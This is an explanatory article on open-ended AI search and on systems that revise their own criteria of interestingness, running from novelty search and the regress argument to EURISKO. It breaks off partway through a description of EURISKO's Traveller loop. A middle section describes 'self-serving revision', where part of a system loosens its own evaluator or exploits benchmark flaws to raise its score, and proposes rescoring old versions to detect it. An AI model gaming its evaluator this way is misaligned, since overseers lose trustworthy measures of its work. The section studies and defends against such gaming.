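# Open-ended AI systems that revise their own standard of what is interesting

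## What an interestingness criterion is and how a system can change its own

Open-ended search is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which programs keep producing new things, such as robot behaviours, computer code or mathematical ideas, without a fixed goal. Most machine learning starts with an objective. A designer picks a number, such as the share of photographs a program labels correctly, and the program adjusts itself to raise it. An open-ended program makes variations on its earlier finds, keeps some of them and builds on those. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, trace this approach to artificial life, a field that studies how biological evolution keeps innovating and tries to make software do the same.

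An interestingness criterion is whatever determines which variations the program keeps. It may be a formula, a learned model or an instruction in plain English. Critics say this criterion is an objective under another name, since somebody chose it and it steers everything the program finds. One answer is to let the program change the criterion as it runs. It is not obvious whether that removes the hidden objective or only moves it into whatever governs the changes.

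A program needs a criterion beyond novelty to decide what to keep. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. They are novel if an observer who stopped learning at any point would always encounter a less predictable product later. They are learnable if studying more of the past products makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because nothing less predictable follows once the observer has learned that it is static. A television that jumps between unrelated channels is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Although the definition does not mention interestingness, Hughes and colleagues place it in the observer's choice of loss function, the measure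 of prediction error, because that choice determines which features of a product are worth predicting.

There are also too many learnable things to pursue them all. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent (a program that acts in some environment) that spends forever rearranging silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is new and learnable, but no person would think it worth the time. They call the inability to quantify interestingness an "Achilles Heel" of the field. In one experiment, in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, they mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 dull ones, made by changing a number ("collect N wood"), and 1,023 that were far too hard. They gave a large language model a list of what the agent could already do and asked it which other tasks people would find interesting. They then cut the sampling weight of any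 task the model labelled boring to a thousandth.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model because they no longer trusted formulas to measure interestingness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review many proposed formulas in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. These measure how rarely a program has encountered something, how badly it predicts that thing, or how much it improves by studying it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose, as a general measure, how much further the thing will help the program compress its data. A program that maximises such a number tends to find easy ways to raise it, such as producing many trivial things that differ only superficially. A language model has its own weakness as a criterion. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) finds that exploring agents either define interestingness relative to themselves or borrow it from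 a model, and that in neither case does anyone compare the result with what people actually select.

### Novelty search

The best-known criterion of this kind is a formula simple enough to work through by hand. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, gave the full account of novelty search, a method they had first described in 2008. Their motive was that objectives can mislead. Fingers stuck in a woven finger trap come free only if their owner first pushes them together, so a search that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would never find the way out. Novelty search drops the objective and scores each candidate by how much it differs from earlier ones:

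1. Run each candidate and record its descriptor, the list of features by which the program compares two things. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded only the coordinates of the spot where the robot stood when time ran out. The set of all values that those features can take is the descriptor space.
2. Find the k items with the nearest descriptors, looking both in the current population and in the archive, the stored collection of earlier finds.
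3. Average the k distances. The average is the candidate's novelty.
4. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest novelty, and add a candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a set threshold.

In the notation of *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), slightly simplified, the score of a candidate x is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(v_i)\big)$$

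where φ is the function that turns a candidate into its descriptor and v₁ to vₖ are the k nearest items. Suppose k is 3. A robot that ends in a crowded corner, at distances 1, 1 and 2 from its nearest predecessors, scores about 1.3. A robot that ends in an unvisited corridor, at distances 8, 9 and 13, scores 10 and becomes a parent. (Lehman and Stanley squared the distances, which gives far neighbours more weight.)

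Lehman and Stanley's harder maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm with the same settings 40 times under each scoring method. When the score was closeness to the goal, 3 runs produced a robot that could solve the maze, compared with 4 when scores were random. Novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, after an average of 35,109 trials. With a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search's best gaits averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for a search that rewarded distance walked. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They expect it to struggle with problems such as pattern classification, where the task itself puts few limits on how candidate solutions can differ.

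### The charge of a hidden objective

Critics reply that these searches still have an objective, though an indirect one. Somebody chose the descriptor, and Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, conclude that what novelty search explores, how diverse its finds are and how well it ultimately performs all depend on that person's beliefs. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, makes a similar point about the formula. The method of calculating novelty is part of an evaluation function that is central to these algorithms and comes from outside the evolving system. Other systems leave the choice to an evaluator, a program or model that scores outputs (called a judge when it is a language model), and the preferences in its training data or instructions then steer the search. A task generator, the part of a system that invents the problems it will work on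 next, excludes in advance every problem it cannot express. A hidden objective is a goal that steers a supposedly goal-free search through its criterion, descriptor, evaluator or task generator.

Lehman and Stanley supply much of the evidence for this themselves. They write that the measure of novelty "must be fitted to the domain", and they chose the robot's final position because the task in a maze is to reach a certain place. When they kept the formula but used closeness to the goal as the descriptor, successes fell from 39 of 40 runs to 11. The results also depended on the surroundings. With two outer walls removed, robots could always end up somewhere new by wandering into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

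Still, these results support the charge less than they first appear to. The descriptor with more information about the goal performed worse, because it treated all points at the same distance from the goal as identical, however far apart they were. Precision also mattered little. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one did no significant harm, and a grid that divided the whole maze into 16 squares still led to solutions, though it took about three times as many trials. The choice of descriptor therefore affects the search by determining which differences count, not by telling it which direction to take.

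Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what a designer hopes for, from the explicit incentives, which determine what the program selects. In ordinary machine learning, the incentives are nearly always a direct translation of the hope. In open-ended search, they are closer to a guess about which pressures will produce something good. Evolution similarly selected for survival and reproduction, and human intelligence resulted. *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022) argues that open-ended work can still have an objective in the first sense, since Elvis and his band made unplanned discoveries in the studio while trying to record a good song. That is probably true of every open-ended system anyone has built, so it reveals little about any particular one. The claim that a system has an objective matters more when it is about the explicit incentives,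 and an experimenter can test it by changing one part of them and seeing whether the system's discoveries change.

Raisbeck and colleagues discuss attempts to avoid subjectivity by choosing a neutral descriptor, such as the computer's entire memory state or a record of what an agent does in a chosen set of situations. The second still requires somebody to choose the situations and decide how much each one counts. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) takes its descriptors from a model trained on images and text, and acknowledges that this shifts the subjectivity to the model, which stands in for a human observer.

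### What a system could revise, and what could go wrong

If no neutral choice is available, a designer can at least avoid making the choice final. A system might revise any of the following:

- The formula: the system could replace mean distance with another measure, such as how much it learns from each item.
- The descriptor: Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, propose learning the features that people had until then designed by hand.
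- The evaluator: the system could retrain its judge, rewrite the judge's instructions or install a different one.
- The task generator: the system could begin to pose kinds of problem that it could not pose before.
- The procedure for choosing what to build on: in *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent may use, combine or replace the standard rules for picking which earlier finds to develop.

The revision rule is whatever decides when and how the criterion changes. It might be a line of code that retrains the descriptor every fifty generations, a test that a new judge has to pass, or a language model's discretion. Taylor observes that a hard-coded mechanism for change can change things only in hard-coded ways. The same limit applies to a further rule for revising the revision rule, which starts a regress.

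A system with complete freedom to revise its criterion could count almost anything as a discovery. Hughes and colleagues address a similar problem by requiring the observer in their definition to fix the loss function in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could declare any system open-ended by discarding its products and making up others that happened to be novel and learnable. The usual safeguard for a system that revises its own criterion is an anchor, a source of judgement that the system cannot rewrite, such as human labels, executable tests or physical measurements.

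Without a good anchor, the criterion may drift, meaning that it gradually moves away from what the system's designers or users would endorse, without any part of the system gaining from the change. Suppose a book club founded to read widely picks each new book for its similarity to the last few that members enjoyed. Five years later, it reads only Scandinavian crime novels. Each choice was reasonable and nobody gained from the narrowing, but the founders would be dismayed by the result.

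Self-serving revision is a change to the criterion, or to how it is applied, that raises the score of the part of the system that made the change, even though that part's work is no better. For example, a driving school that runs its own tests and advertises its pass rate could raise that rate by dropping parallel parking or by marking the same test more leniently, without its students driving any better. In software, this can happen without any intention to cheat. If one variant of a program happens to have a more lenient judge, selection for high scores will favour that variant.

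Either problem can look like progress because the scores rise. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that a judge adapted to a system's own outputs may become more permissive, and recommends saving earlier versions of the system and rescoring them with each version of the judge. If an unchanged version now scores higher, the judge has changed. (The driving school could do the same by marking films of last year's candidates by this year's standard.) This check cannot distinguish drift from self-serving revision. To do that, someone has to find out whether the part of the system that made the change also benefited from it.

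### Agents that change their evaluators

These questions mattered mostly to specialists when open-ended search meant robots in simulated mazes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-improving agents are now moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. Such an agent consists of a large pretrained model and a surrounding scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and it can rewrite parts of that scaffold based on experience. Several research systems also edit their own code, keeping the versions that score better on a benchmark.

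Until recently, agents could not change the benchmark that scored them. *Hyperagents* (2026) states that a fully self-referential system should be able to modify every part of itself, including its evaluation, although its main experiments do not go that far. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) do make evaluation part of the self-improvement loop in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, using learned evaluators that evolve alongside the agents they score. They do this because some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no direct benchmark, and where benchmarks exist, agents may reach the maximum score or learn to exploit flaws in the benchmark.

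*VeriEvolve* (2026) finds that each of these recent systems still checks an improved evaluator against an external benchmark, a formal verifier, a ground-truth anchor or human judgement. The people who choose that check therefore keep some influence over what counts as worth finding, even after the system has changed its evaluator.

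## The regress argument and what it proves

A program that can rewrite its own criterion may seem to have no fixed standard left. A short argument shows that something stays fixed all the same. It has three premises:

1. At each step t, the system has a criterion, Iₜ.
2. It also has a history, Hₜ, which contains everything it has recorded so far: its archive, its past scores and any input from people or instruments.
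3. A revision rule, R, produces the next criterion from the current criterion and the history, and nothing else plays a part.

In symbols,

$$I_{t+1} = R(I_t, H_t)$$

Applying the rule twice gives I₂ = R(R(I₀, H₀), H₁). After t steps,

$$I_t = F_t(I_0, H_0, H_1, \dots, H_{t-1})$$

where Fₜ is just R applied t times. The criterion may have changed at every step, but R has not changed at all.

Letting the system rewrite R as well does not avoid this, because some procedure must then turn the old rule into the new one. If U is that procedure, the criterion and the rule change together:

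$$(I_{t+1}, R_{t+1}) = U(I_t, R_t, H_t)$$

and U is now the part that stays fixed. A designer could make U revisable too, and so on upwards, which is the regress. On a real computer it is finite. It ends, at the latest, with the interpreter, the program that carries out whatever instructions it finds in memory. Random choices make no difference, since the random numbers can count as part of the history.

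None of this is very controversial, because it is true of anything that runs on a computer. Critics usually want the stronger conclusion that whatever stays fixed is the system's real objective, only harder to see. To reach it, they must also assume that any fixed thing that influences what a system keeps is an objective. This assumption is much easier to doubt than the other premises.

### Two drawings and two revision rules

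A small example shows how much can depend on a revision rule. Suppose a program collects drawings and records two numbers for each, size and hue. The archive holds five drawings, with sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and hues 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The program can compare drawings by size or by hue, and a new drawing's novelty is its distance from the nearest archived one. Two new drawings arrive, and the archive has room for one.

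| Candidate | Size | Hue | Novelty by size | Novelty by hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

If the revision rule chooses the feature with the larger variance (average squared distance from the mean) in the archive, the program compares by size and keeps P, because the variance is 2 for size and 0.24 for hue. The program compares by hue and keeps Q if the rule instead chooses the feature with the smaller variance, although neither rule includes a preference for large or colourful drawings.

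Under the first rule, adding P to the archive raises the variance of size to 6.67 and lowers that of hue to 0.22. In the next round the program therefore chooses size again, which reinforces its first choice, and Q still scores 0. This will continue unless the drawings that the program keeps for their size happen to vary widely in hue. Under the opposite rule, adding Q raises the variance of hue to 8.22 and lowers that of size to 1.67. The program then corrects its first choice by switching to size, and if P is still on offer, P now scores 4 and can join Q in the archive.

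Anyone could work this out from the rules without knowing which drawings would turn up. The first rule pushes the collection towards extremes on one feature, and the second pushes it towards variety on both. The critics seem right to call these tendencies hidden objectives. They could also point out that the programmer's choice of units, which probably took no thought, can determine which drawing is kept. If the programmer had measured hue in units a tenth as large, the archived hues would be 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, with a variance of 24, and the first rule would have chosen hue and kept Q.

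### When a fixed rule amounts to an objective

It does not follow that every fixed part of a program contains an objective. Any program can be described as maximising a score that is 1 for whatever it does next and 0 for everything else, but so can a pocket calculator or a program that keeps drawings at random. Because such a score exists for every program, its existence doesn't help us predict what a particular program will do, and nobody could write the score down without first running the program.

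An objective is informative if somebody can state it more briefly than the behaviour it explains and use it to predict choices they have not yet seen. "Prefer the feature that already varies most" meets that standard. The interpreter at the bottom of the regress does not, because the same interpreter runs both variance rules, and studying it would not help predict whether P or Q will win.

Many fixed procedures influence results without determining them. The United States used its constitution's amendment procedure to ban alcohol in 1919 and to lift the ban in 1933. Nobody could have predicted from the procedure alone whether alcohol would be legal. But the procedure does favour whatever the constitution already contains, because it requires large majorities. A revision rule that replaces a criterion only after strong evidence against it would similarly favour the existing criterion.

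The regress argument proves that a self-revising system has a fixed part. Whether that part steers the system towards anything in particular depends on what the part is, so people have to examine each case separately.

### What a revised descriptor can do

The regress argument also leaves open whether revision achieves anything, but in novelty search it can. Novelty search scores an item by the distances between its descriptor and those in the archive, so two items with the same descriptor are equally novel, however large the archive or long the run. In the example, Q and the third archived drawing both have size 3, so a program that compares drawings only by size can never distinguish them. Once it switches to hue, they are 8 units apart.

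The gain is limited because no revision can separate two items that have the same value under every descriptor R could produce, whatever the history. The program in the example can only switch between size and hue, so it will never distinguish a horse from a teapot of the same size and hue.

The programmer could have recorded both features from the start, and a fixed descriptor with both would separate everything that the switching program can separate. (With ordinary straight-line distance, P would score about 4.1 and Q about 7.1, so Q would win.) But somebody would still have to decide how many units of size are worth one unit of hue. The approach also gets worse as features are added. Two photographs of the same wall differ in thousands of pixels, so if the descriptor included every pixel, each photograph would count as a discovery. A useful criterion has to ignore most differences. Revision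 lets a system change which differences it ignores after its results show what it tends to find, which a designer could not have known in advance.

### Transformation as search one level up

The idea that changing the rules is a special kind of creativity is older than these systems. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a conceptual space, the range of ideas that a style or theory permits, from transforming that space. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, formalized this distinction and concluded that exploration and transformation are less different than they seem.

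In the model, a creative system has three sets of rules. One defines which ideas belong to the space, another determines how the creator moves from idea to idea, and the last assigns value to the results. All three are written in some language. Transforming the system means replacing the membership rules or the search rules with others from that language. But the possible rules also form a space, and finding better ones requires a way to move through it and a way to value the rules found there. Transformation is therefore exploration at a higher level, with the same kinds of rules.

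In Wiggins's model, the higher level rates a change as valuable if it lets the system reach at least one new idea that scores well under the existing evaluation rules. An example is August Kekulé's discovery that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had considered only chains, so allowing a ring changed the membership rules. The ring succeeded because it explained the chemical data, which chemists already wanted a structure to do.

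This is probably the most precise form of the critics' case. The rules for what to consider and how to search can both change, while the evaluation rules stay fixed and determine which changes are accepted. This fits benzene well but art less well, since people who accept a new style may come to value different things from those who reject it. Wiggins recognises that discoveries can change the evaluation rules, but leaves that and the question of what would happen at the next level up for future work.

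The model lists ways a creative system can get stuck, and the list shows the drawback of a fixed evaluation. If the search never reaches anything valuable, the system can change how it searches. If the space contains nothing valuable, it can change the space. If nothing in the whole universe of possible ideas has value under its evaluation rules, which Wiggins calls "hopeless uninspiration", neither change will help, and the designer has to step in. A system that could revise its evaluation might get unstuck on its own. But it could also do so by changing the evaluation to count whatever it already had as valuable, which is the simplest form of self-serving revision.

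Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, accept that transformation is a kind of search but dispute that this makes it the same as ordinary search. In their model, transformation changes a topology, meaning how likely the creator is to come upon each new idea given the ideas already found. Kekulé was unlikely to see the benzene ring because it was such an unusual solution, not because any rule forbade it. A creator works within one topology until progress stops, then looks for another, and this second search is probably much slower than the first.

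They also think the second search probably has a different objective. It might score a topology by the best work found with it so far or by a weighted average of all the work, and they leave open whether novelty should count too. The choice can change which topology ranks higher. Suppose one topology, or way of looking at a problem, has led to works worth 9, 1 and 1, and another to works worth 5, 5 and 5. The first ranks higher if only the best work counts, but the second has the higher plain average.

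This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that moving up a level changes nothing, because somebody who knew only how the system valued individual works could not predict which topology it would adopt. But it doesn't answer the regress, since somebody still has to choose the score for topologies. Luke and Cronin offer a framework and no experiment. They say that few others have studied transformational creativity. Of 755 papers at the main conference on computational creativity from 2010 to 2025, they found 37 that discussed it more than in passing.

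### Systems that modify all of themselves

If every level needs another above it, one way to stop the regress is to have a single level that can modify itself. *Hyperagents* favors self-reference for this reason, warning that adding another meta-level to improve the existing one "merely shifts the issue upward". Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, examine the idea in neural networks, where one can prove things about it.

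In an ordinary network, a fixed learning algorithm adjusts the weights, and the activations change as the network runs. A self-referential network can change all of its own variables, including the weights that govern how it makes changes. It can therefore learn, learn how to learn, improve how it learns to learn, and so on, without a separate mechanism for each level.

But the same paper proves that for any self-referential network, there is a network with fixed weights and a changing memory that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. This second network, if large enough, can store all the variables of the first in its memory. Its weights can be set so that at each step it reads those variables, works out what the first network would change them to, and writes the results back. So behaviour alone can't distinguish a network that seems to rewrite itself completely from one whose weights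 never change. This is the regress argument again, with the second network's weights in the role of U.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude that self-reference gives no advantage in what a network can represent, but they think it reduces how much people have to design. Somebody has to set the fixed weights of the second network, usually with a learning algorithm that people wrote. A network that can modify everything can produce its own changes. Their method starts with a randomly initialised network and keeps the versions it turns itself into. Versions that receive more reward run more often, and no outside algorithm prescribes how to alter them.

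They tried this on three small problems. In the first, the network had to choose between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, it always chose the rewarding lever, though a simple method that made random changes and kept the best did just as well. In the second, it had to balance a pole on a moving cart. Here the self-modifying network improved faster than the random-change method, which suggests that selection had favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour. In the third, the levers' rewards swapped at random intervals. The network learned to follow the swaps, provided it received its reward as an input.

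The regress stops early in this system, without a long series of learning algorithms stacked on one another. What remains is the network's architecture, the rule that better versions run more often, and the reward. The reward matters most for the question of hidden objectives, and the network cannot change it. Self-reference removed the need for people to specify how the system improves, but they still specified what counts as improvement. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection rule is itself a very small learning algorithm.

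The paper also shows that a network that can change all of its own weights still cannot make every possible change to them. A layer with N units may have N² weights, so the network has to use each activation to update many weights. It therefore cannot choose each weight's new value independently in a single step.

### Input from outside

The discussion so far has mostly concerned the revision rule and the starting criterion. The history, which is the formula's other input, may matter more because the program does not set all of it.

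Suppose the drawing program gives hue a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives size the rest. Each month, visitors to a gallery vote for a weight v, and the program moves halfway towards their vote:

$$w_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} w_t + \tfrac{1}{2} v_t$$

After t months, the starting weight contributes w₀/2ᵗ, which is less than a thousandth after ten months. If the visitors vote for 0.8 every month, the program ends up close to 0.8 whether it began at 0 or at 1. The rule has stayed the same, and the criterion is a function of the starting point and the history, as the regress argument requires. But the value of 0.8 comes from the visitors, and nobody could learn it by reading the program alone.

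The designer keeps some influence, having chosen to ask visitors rather than, say, art dealers, and to ask them only about size and hue. A subtler problem arises if visitors see only the drawings that the program has already kept. Its earlier choices then shape their votes, so some of the input that seems to come from outside comes from the program itself.

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) measured what outside input contributes in a much simpler setting, cellular automata. These are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. A row of w cells has only 2ʷ possible states, so if it runs alone under a fixed rule, it must start repeating within 2ʷ steps.

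They paired one row, the "organism", with an environment, and let the organism's rule change as it ran. They counted a run as open-ended if it passed two tests. The organism's states or rules had to go on without repeating for longer than an isolated row could manage, and its sequence of states had to be one that no single fixed rule would produce. They tried three ways of changing the rule:

- The new rule depended on the organism's own state, its current rule and the state of the environment. The system compared how often each pattern of three cells occurred in the two rows, and it reversed the organism's response to any pattern that was at least as common in the organism.
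- The new rule depended only on the environment, which always had eight cells.
- The rule changed at random.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended. For rules that depended on the organism's own state, it gives results for two environment sizes.

| Width of organism | Own state, environment of equal width | Own state, environment 2.5 times as wide | Environment only | Random changes |
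|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.70 | 0.0005 |

Adams and colleagues favour the rules that depend on the system's own state, because these hold up best as the organism grows. The results support this, but a system whose rules depended on its own state still needed an environment larger than itself. When the environment was only as wide as the organism, these rules did worse than environment-only rules at every width up to 6, though part of that gap arose because the environment-only runs had eight cells to draw on. When the environment was half as wide as the organism, none of the sampled runs was open-ended at any width.

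The experiment bears on the regress in two ways. First, the organism and the environment together form a closed system with fixed instructions, which must eventually repeat. Two rows of three cells have 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 combinations of states and organism rules, compared with 8 states for an isolated row of three. Adams and colleagues accept this and conclude that only part of a larger system can be open-ended. Second, the procedure that updated the organism's rule never changed, as one would expect from the regress argument. Yet the statistics stayed much the same when they tried other versions of that procedure, while changing the size of the environment made a large difference. At least here, the fixed procedure explained less than the input did. The comparison is limited because avoiding repetition is a much weaker achievement than finding something interesting.

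Researchers in computational creativity call the independence that a self-revising system might have "creative autonomy." A system has it if it judges work without consulting anyone, changes its standards without being told when or how, and does neither purely at random. A program cut off from people would still only work through possibilities whose odds its programmer set before it started. Contact with many people could make it more independent. A single critic can keep praising and complaining until the system likes what the critic likes, but this is much harder for any one critic to do when there are dozens who disagree.

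In Luke and Cronin's similar model, creators pass on to one another their aesthetics and ways of looking at a problem, as well as their finished works. None of this formally escapes the regress, since the opinions of others enter through the history and a fixed procedure combines them, but it does change who can steer the result. If no individual can push the system towards a criterion of their choosing, it makes little sense to say that the criterion is secretly the programmer's. The system did not necessarily choose the criterion in any rich sense either, because a crowd can produce an outcome that nobody in it chose.

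### Who decides what is relevant

A more radical objection starts from the fact that input has to arrive in some form. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that no algorithm can work out for itself what is relevant. A program operates in what they call a small world, where somebody has already defined the possible problems and the terms for describing them. An organism lives in a large world, where almost anything might matter and the useful signals are few and ambiguous. It has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can solve it.

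Jaeger and colleagues consider whether a program could decide what is relevant by treating relevance as one more thing to optimise. It would need a set of candidate features to search through. Choosing that set is another problem of relevance, which needs its own set of candidates, and so on without end. No one can write a general definition to stop the regress, because the features that matter in different situations have no essential property in common. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that an outside programmer always has to supply the frame. In their view, living things are different because they build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own. Jaeger and colleagues believe no algorithm can completely capture how an organism's goals, actions and opportunities shape one another.

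If they are right, the critics of self-revising systems have understated their case. A system that revises its criterion would still be choosing among options that someone else made meaningful. The drawing program is an example. It receives only two numbers for each drawing, so it will never discover texture.

The objection is weaker against a system with a broader frame. A program that receives whole images and can write new code to analyse them still works within fixed limits that somebody set, but those limits exclude very little that a person would call a feature of a drawing, and they do not favour any particular discovery. Jaeger and colleagues also compare their claim to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, according to which any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some true statements unproved. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the theorems are about proof, and a program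 can pick out useful features without proving that its list is complete.

The argument's account of how organisms escape the regress is also open to question. An animal's goals affect what it does, and what it does affects which goals make sense, but this mutual dependence does not by itself put the process beyond computation. Programs routinely solve equations in which each unknown depends on the others, by guessing values and then correcting them in turn. Some other property of living things would have to explain why they can escape the regress and programs cannot.

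*Realize What Matters* (2026) takes the same theory in the opposite direction, translating relevance realization into computational principles for organising more information than can be handled at once. It keeps the idea that relevance depends on the task and emerges through continued interaction with the environment. This does not refute Jaeger and colleagues, who allow that a program can partly imitate the process and would point out that the task still comes from outside the program. But it suggests that their conclusion matters less in practice than in philosophy, since a partial imitation may be good enough for someone who wants a program to notice new kinds of difference.

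### Present standards and past experience

Even a system with a broad frame and plenty of outside input has to begin somewhere. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in 2008 that reflection must start from the standards one already has, because anyone who asks whether a standard is good has to answer using either that standard or another. A self-revising system's first revision therefore always reflects the criterion or the rule that its designers installed.

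That seems correct, but a system that starts from a standard need not keep it. A film critic who prizes originality may notice that she has praised the same plot six times, and trust her taste less. Her standard gave her grounds for correcting how she applied it. Revision rules also differ in how much they depend on the present criterion. The variance rules in the drawing example don't use it directly, although it has shaped the archive they measure. At the other extreme, a system that judges new goals only by its present goal will tend to protect the present one. A designer can test where a system falls between these extremes by starting several copies with different criteria and giving them all the same input. If the copies end up agreeing, as those of the gallery program would, the starting criterion has little lasting influence.

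The remaining position concerns the criterion itself. Kenneth Stanley, who developed novelty search with Lehman, has argued for years that people should pursue what interests them without a goal. In *The Trap of the Objective (Ep. 288)*, an interview with Jim O'Shaughnessy, he answers listeners' frequent objection that this amounts to acting at random by saying that calling something interesting draws on "my entire life experience, all of my intellect". Such a judgement may even use more information than judging progress towards a distant goal, because people know a good deal about their own past and very little about the circumstances in which an ambitious goal would become achievable.

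Stanley's evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where a couple of thousand people bred pictures by choosing which ones would reproduce. Stanley was breeding variations on an alien face that another visitor had found when the eyes moved down the face and began to look like wheels. After a few more choices, the picture was a car. Nobody who wanted a car would have started from that face. The site had recorded every choice, so Stanley and colleagues could check whether this was a fluke. Almost every notable picture had a similar history, in which the important ancestor looked nothing like the result and whoever found it had been looking for something else.

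For Stanley, a judgement of interest can be well informed without being an objective, because the person making it doesn't specify a future state or measure the distance to one. A critic can answer that the experience behind the judgement is a fixed or slowly changing influence that steers the search. This is true, and Stanley implies it when he insists that such choices are not random. The disagreement is partly about the word "objective". Picbreeder had no objective in the sense of a target, but its visitors had many lasting preferences that made some outcomes more likely than others. Stanley estimates that more than 99.99% of the pictures the site could produce were worthless, yet people kept finding skulls, butterflies and faces. Somebody who knew what people like to look at might have predicted the faces, but could hardly have predicted that one of them would lead to a car.

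## EURISKO, a program that rated its own rules

Picbreeder relied on what its visitors had already learned to find interesting. In the 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, tried to write that kind of knowledge down as rules for a program. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes Lenat's first attempt, AM (Automated Mathematician). It started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a concept, and another was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. AM got from combining sets to addition, then to multiplication, and then to divisors. A heuristic about extreme cases then led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

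AM's criterion for interestingness also consisted of heuristics, all written by Lenat, whereas FERMAT, a much later program, evolves such a measure. Some of AM's heuristics are preserved in SAILDART, an archive of old Stanford computer files. By one of these, a thing is interesting if several interesting conjectures refer to it, and by another, if it has a rare kind of connection to something that arose in a very different way.

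After about 200 discoveries, AM began to produce oddities, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its concepts that Lenat counted as good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. He thought this happened because he had written the heuristics for sets, while AM was now working on numbers. Adding new heuristics raised the share slightly, but he wanted a program that could produce them without him. AM was badly suited to this because the condition of a heuristic could be almost any piece of code in LISP, the programming language Lenat used. He admits in his thesis text in SAILDART that this freedom made it hard for AM to inspect its heuristics or build new ones.

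### Rules that act on rules

Lenat describes the successor in *EURISKO* (1983). EURISKO stores every concept as a unit, a record with named slots. For example, the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, has slots for what kind of thing it is, who created the unit, and its Worth, a number from 0 to 1000. Heuristics are also units, each with its own Worth, so a heuristic that creates, rates or alters units can do the same to other heuristics. Lenat deliberately made no distinction between rules and rules about rules, which replaced the regress argument's stack of levels with one level that could work on itself.

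In one of his examples, a heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, as a rule called H12 had. EURISKO made a new version of H12 by replacing an AND with an OR in its preliminary condition, the quick test of whether a rule might be relevant. The new version passed that test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most of these were too broad, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being applied and recorded how well it worked. A rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions became permanent, as did a variant of one other rule.

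Lenat needed about six years to get this far. At first each heuristic had two large slots, IF and THEN, which often held more than a page of code. Nearly every alteration made the heuristic useless or worse. He then divided the code among dozens of smaller slots, each with a specific purpose. As the average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, many of the altered heuristics began to work. EURISKO also learned to add slots, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

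The notation matters to the question of hidden objectives because it favours some ideas over others. A program that makes small changes to short pieces of code will mostly find ideas that are short to write in that code. Lenat came to believe that AM had succeeded largely because LISP expresses simple mathematics briefly, and that nobody had planned this advantage. EURISKO could revise its notation by adding slots, but most of its initial notation was Lenat's.

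### One cycle of the Traveller game

EURISKO's best-known results came from Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Lenat typed in 146 units to describe the game, and EURISKO then worked in a loop:

1. Choose a topic. Each topic, such as games or number theory, had its own agenda of tasks. Lenat selected games by pointing to it with a cursor.
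2. Choose a task. EURISKO checked whether the reasons for the highest-rated task still held, and returned it to the agenda if its new rating fell below that of the next task. After a few other tasks, it reached "find examples of PlayTravellerFleetBattle". A general heuristic had put this on the agenda because the unit for fleet battles had no examples.
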